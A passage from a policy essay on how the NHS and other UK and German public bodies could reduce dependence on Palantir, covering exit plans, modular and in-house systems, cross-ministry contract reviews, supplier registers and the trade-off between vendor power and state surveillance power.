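A funded exit plan lists everything the customer would have to replace and sets aside money to replace it. The science committee asked for one for the NHS platform. Since 2022, Britain's bank regulator has expected banks to keep exit plans for important outsourced services and to test them where possible. The NHS could run a similar test by moving one hospital to another system.

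Preparing to switch suppliers could pay for itself. In the earlier invented example, a switching cost of £60m let the supplier charge up to £16.3m a year more than a rival over four years. Cutting that cost to £40m would lower the maximum premium to £10.9m a year. If the supplier would otherwise charge the full premium, the customer could therefore spend up to about £5.4m a year on preparation without losing money. If the supplier would charge less, the spending is insurance that the customer may never use.

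Modular systems, such as the one Greater Manchester's health board uses, let the customer replace one part at a time. Hennessy thinks it would be "very easy" to assemble British components for storage, data preparation and analysis, though not necessarily from one company. The German federal government also prefers a modular system to American software for its police, according to heise online's *Phantom Palantir*. But the customer then has to make the parts work together. If a search fails, the database company may blame the analysis company, leaving public employees to find the fault.

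Building in-house removes the vendor, but the results have varied. Court and probation staff use one in-house tool, Splink, while many ICE agents abandoned another, RAVEn. A government that starts building only when it urgently needs a system may have to rent one anyway. Baden-Württemberg plans to use Gotham only temporarily while it helps develop European software, according to a state parliament document. The document says that no comparable product is ready and mentions analyses that police could have done only hours or days later, or not at all, without such software.

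More frequent tenders help only if other companies bid. Amazon was the only bidder for a ten-year, £472m contract with the British tax authority in March 2026, Computer Weekly reports. Aleksei Turobov, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes reserving a growing share of non-defence public AI spending for British firms (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026, *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report*). This could create more bidders in the long run, but buyers might pay more or get a worse product until then. A British supplier would be less exposed to orders from the US government, but it could be just as hard to replace.

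### Limiting one company's reach across ministries

None of these measures would make anyone responsible for overseeing a supplier's contracts across departments. The government could require a review when one company's contracts in several departments pass a combined threshold. With a threshold of £100m a year, the Ministry of Defence would have needed a review before it signed its deal with Palantir in December 2025. That deal averages about £80m a year, and the NHS Federated Data Platform contract adds about £47m a year if its £330m maximum is spread evenly over seven years. The reviewers could ask whether the contracts end at the same time, whether they depend on the same engineers and what would happen if the company failed.

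Such a review would take time. Britain's competition authority has 40 working days for its first look at a merger, and a similar delay could matter to an army that needs software for a war. A firm cap would be simpler but more harmful, since a hospital could be forced to buy a worse product if the army had already bought the best one. Companies might also avoid a cap by working as subcontractors to a consultancy. The science committee's proposed targets for using more suppliers are a milder version of a cap.

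Financial regulators have already introduced something close to this review. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must keep a register of their technology contracts and show it to regulators. The regulators compare the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which they can now inspect at the suppliers' expense. Banks and insurers can still use these suppliers, so they don't have to give up good products.

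Governments would need a similar register, which the Cabinet Office does not have. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 created a central website where each supplier registers under a single identifier, so officials should be able to add up the published contracts fairly easily. Secret contracts would be harder to include because whoever sees them would need security clearance, and a complete list of the state's sensitive systems would be valuable to a foreign spy.

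A stricter rule would require separate vendors for health and enforcement, so that a disloyal employee or a software flaw at one company could not affect both hospitals and the police. It might also reassure patients. Layla Moran, who chairs the Health and Social Care Committee, told Gill that some NHS staff and patients refuse to use the platform because Palantir runs it. Gill disputed this and pointed to the number of hospitals that had joined.

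The state would lose some of the savings from sharing a supplier, which came to £20m in the earlier invented example of two ministries. It would be cheaper to let one company serve both ministries but bar anyone with access to patient records from working on its police or immigration contracts. This would limit the data any one employee could misuse, but it would not limit the company's bargaining power.

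Using separate vendors would do little to stop ministries from sharing data. The NHS gave patients' addresses to the Home Office without Palantir's help, and ICE shared Medicaid data in an ordinary chat.

### A new supplier under the same law

In November 2026, the interior ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, announced that Celonis, a Munich company, would replace Palantir as the provider of police data analysis next year. Monroy (2026), in *One of four German states ends Palantir contract*, argues that the change does little to address concerns about surveillance and automated analysis. The police will still be able to search joined records. The state does gain some independence from an American vendor whose system had become increasingly costly, according to heise online.

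Other customers may follow. Hesse's interior minister, Roman Poseck, has said he is ready to leave Palantir (Rath, 2026, *Der „Einstieg in den Ausstieg“ von Palantir*), and n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) reports that the state's licence is due to expire in 2027. *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa* (Biselli and Kurz, 2026) found that many European governments are looking for alternatives because they are concerned about dependence, security and democracy.

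Ulrich Kelber, Germany's former data protection commissioner, argues in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (Kelber, 2026) that such systems shift power from citizens to the state, and from the state to private companies. Changing the supplier affects only the second shift.

| Arrangement | Vendor's power over the state | State's power over people |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor, few limits on sharing | High | High |
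| Several vendors, few limits on sharing | Lower | High, though searches may take longer |
| State-built platform, few limits on sharing | Little | High |
| One vendor, strict limits on sharing | High | Lower |
| Several vendors or a state-built platform, strict limits on sharing | Low | Lower |

The last arrangement looks best in the table but has the largest drawbacks. The state loses the savings from using a single supplier, has to employ more engineers, and accepts that some searches will miss something important.

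Some safeguards against the vendor can also strengthen the government. If every department described people, addresses and dates in the same open format, a new supplier could take over more easily, but departments could also share records with much less work. A good exit plan therefore removes some of the accidental protection that incompatible old systems give people.

A state-built platform also removes an outside company that could in principle refuse an unlawful order. The loss is small if Mosley is right that Palantir doesn't pick and choose among elected governments' policies. Government engineers may have less freedom than a company to refuse an order, although they can report abuse to Parliament or the press.

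A government that wants to depend less on one vendor should therefore tighten the rules on data sharing before it makes its systems easier to connect. The NHS can choose a new supplier in the tender that starts in 2027, but whichever company wins, ministers and Parliament will decide whether the Home Office can obtain patients' addresses.
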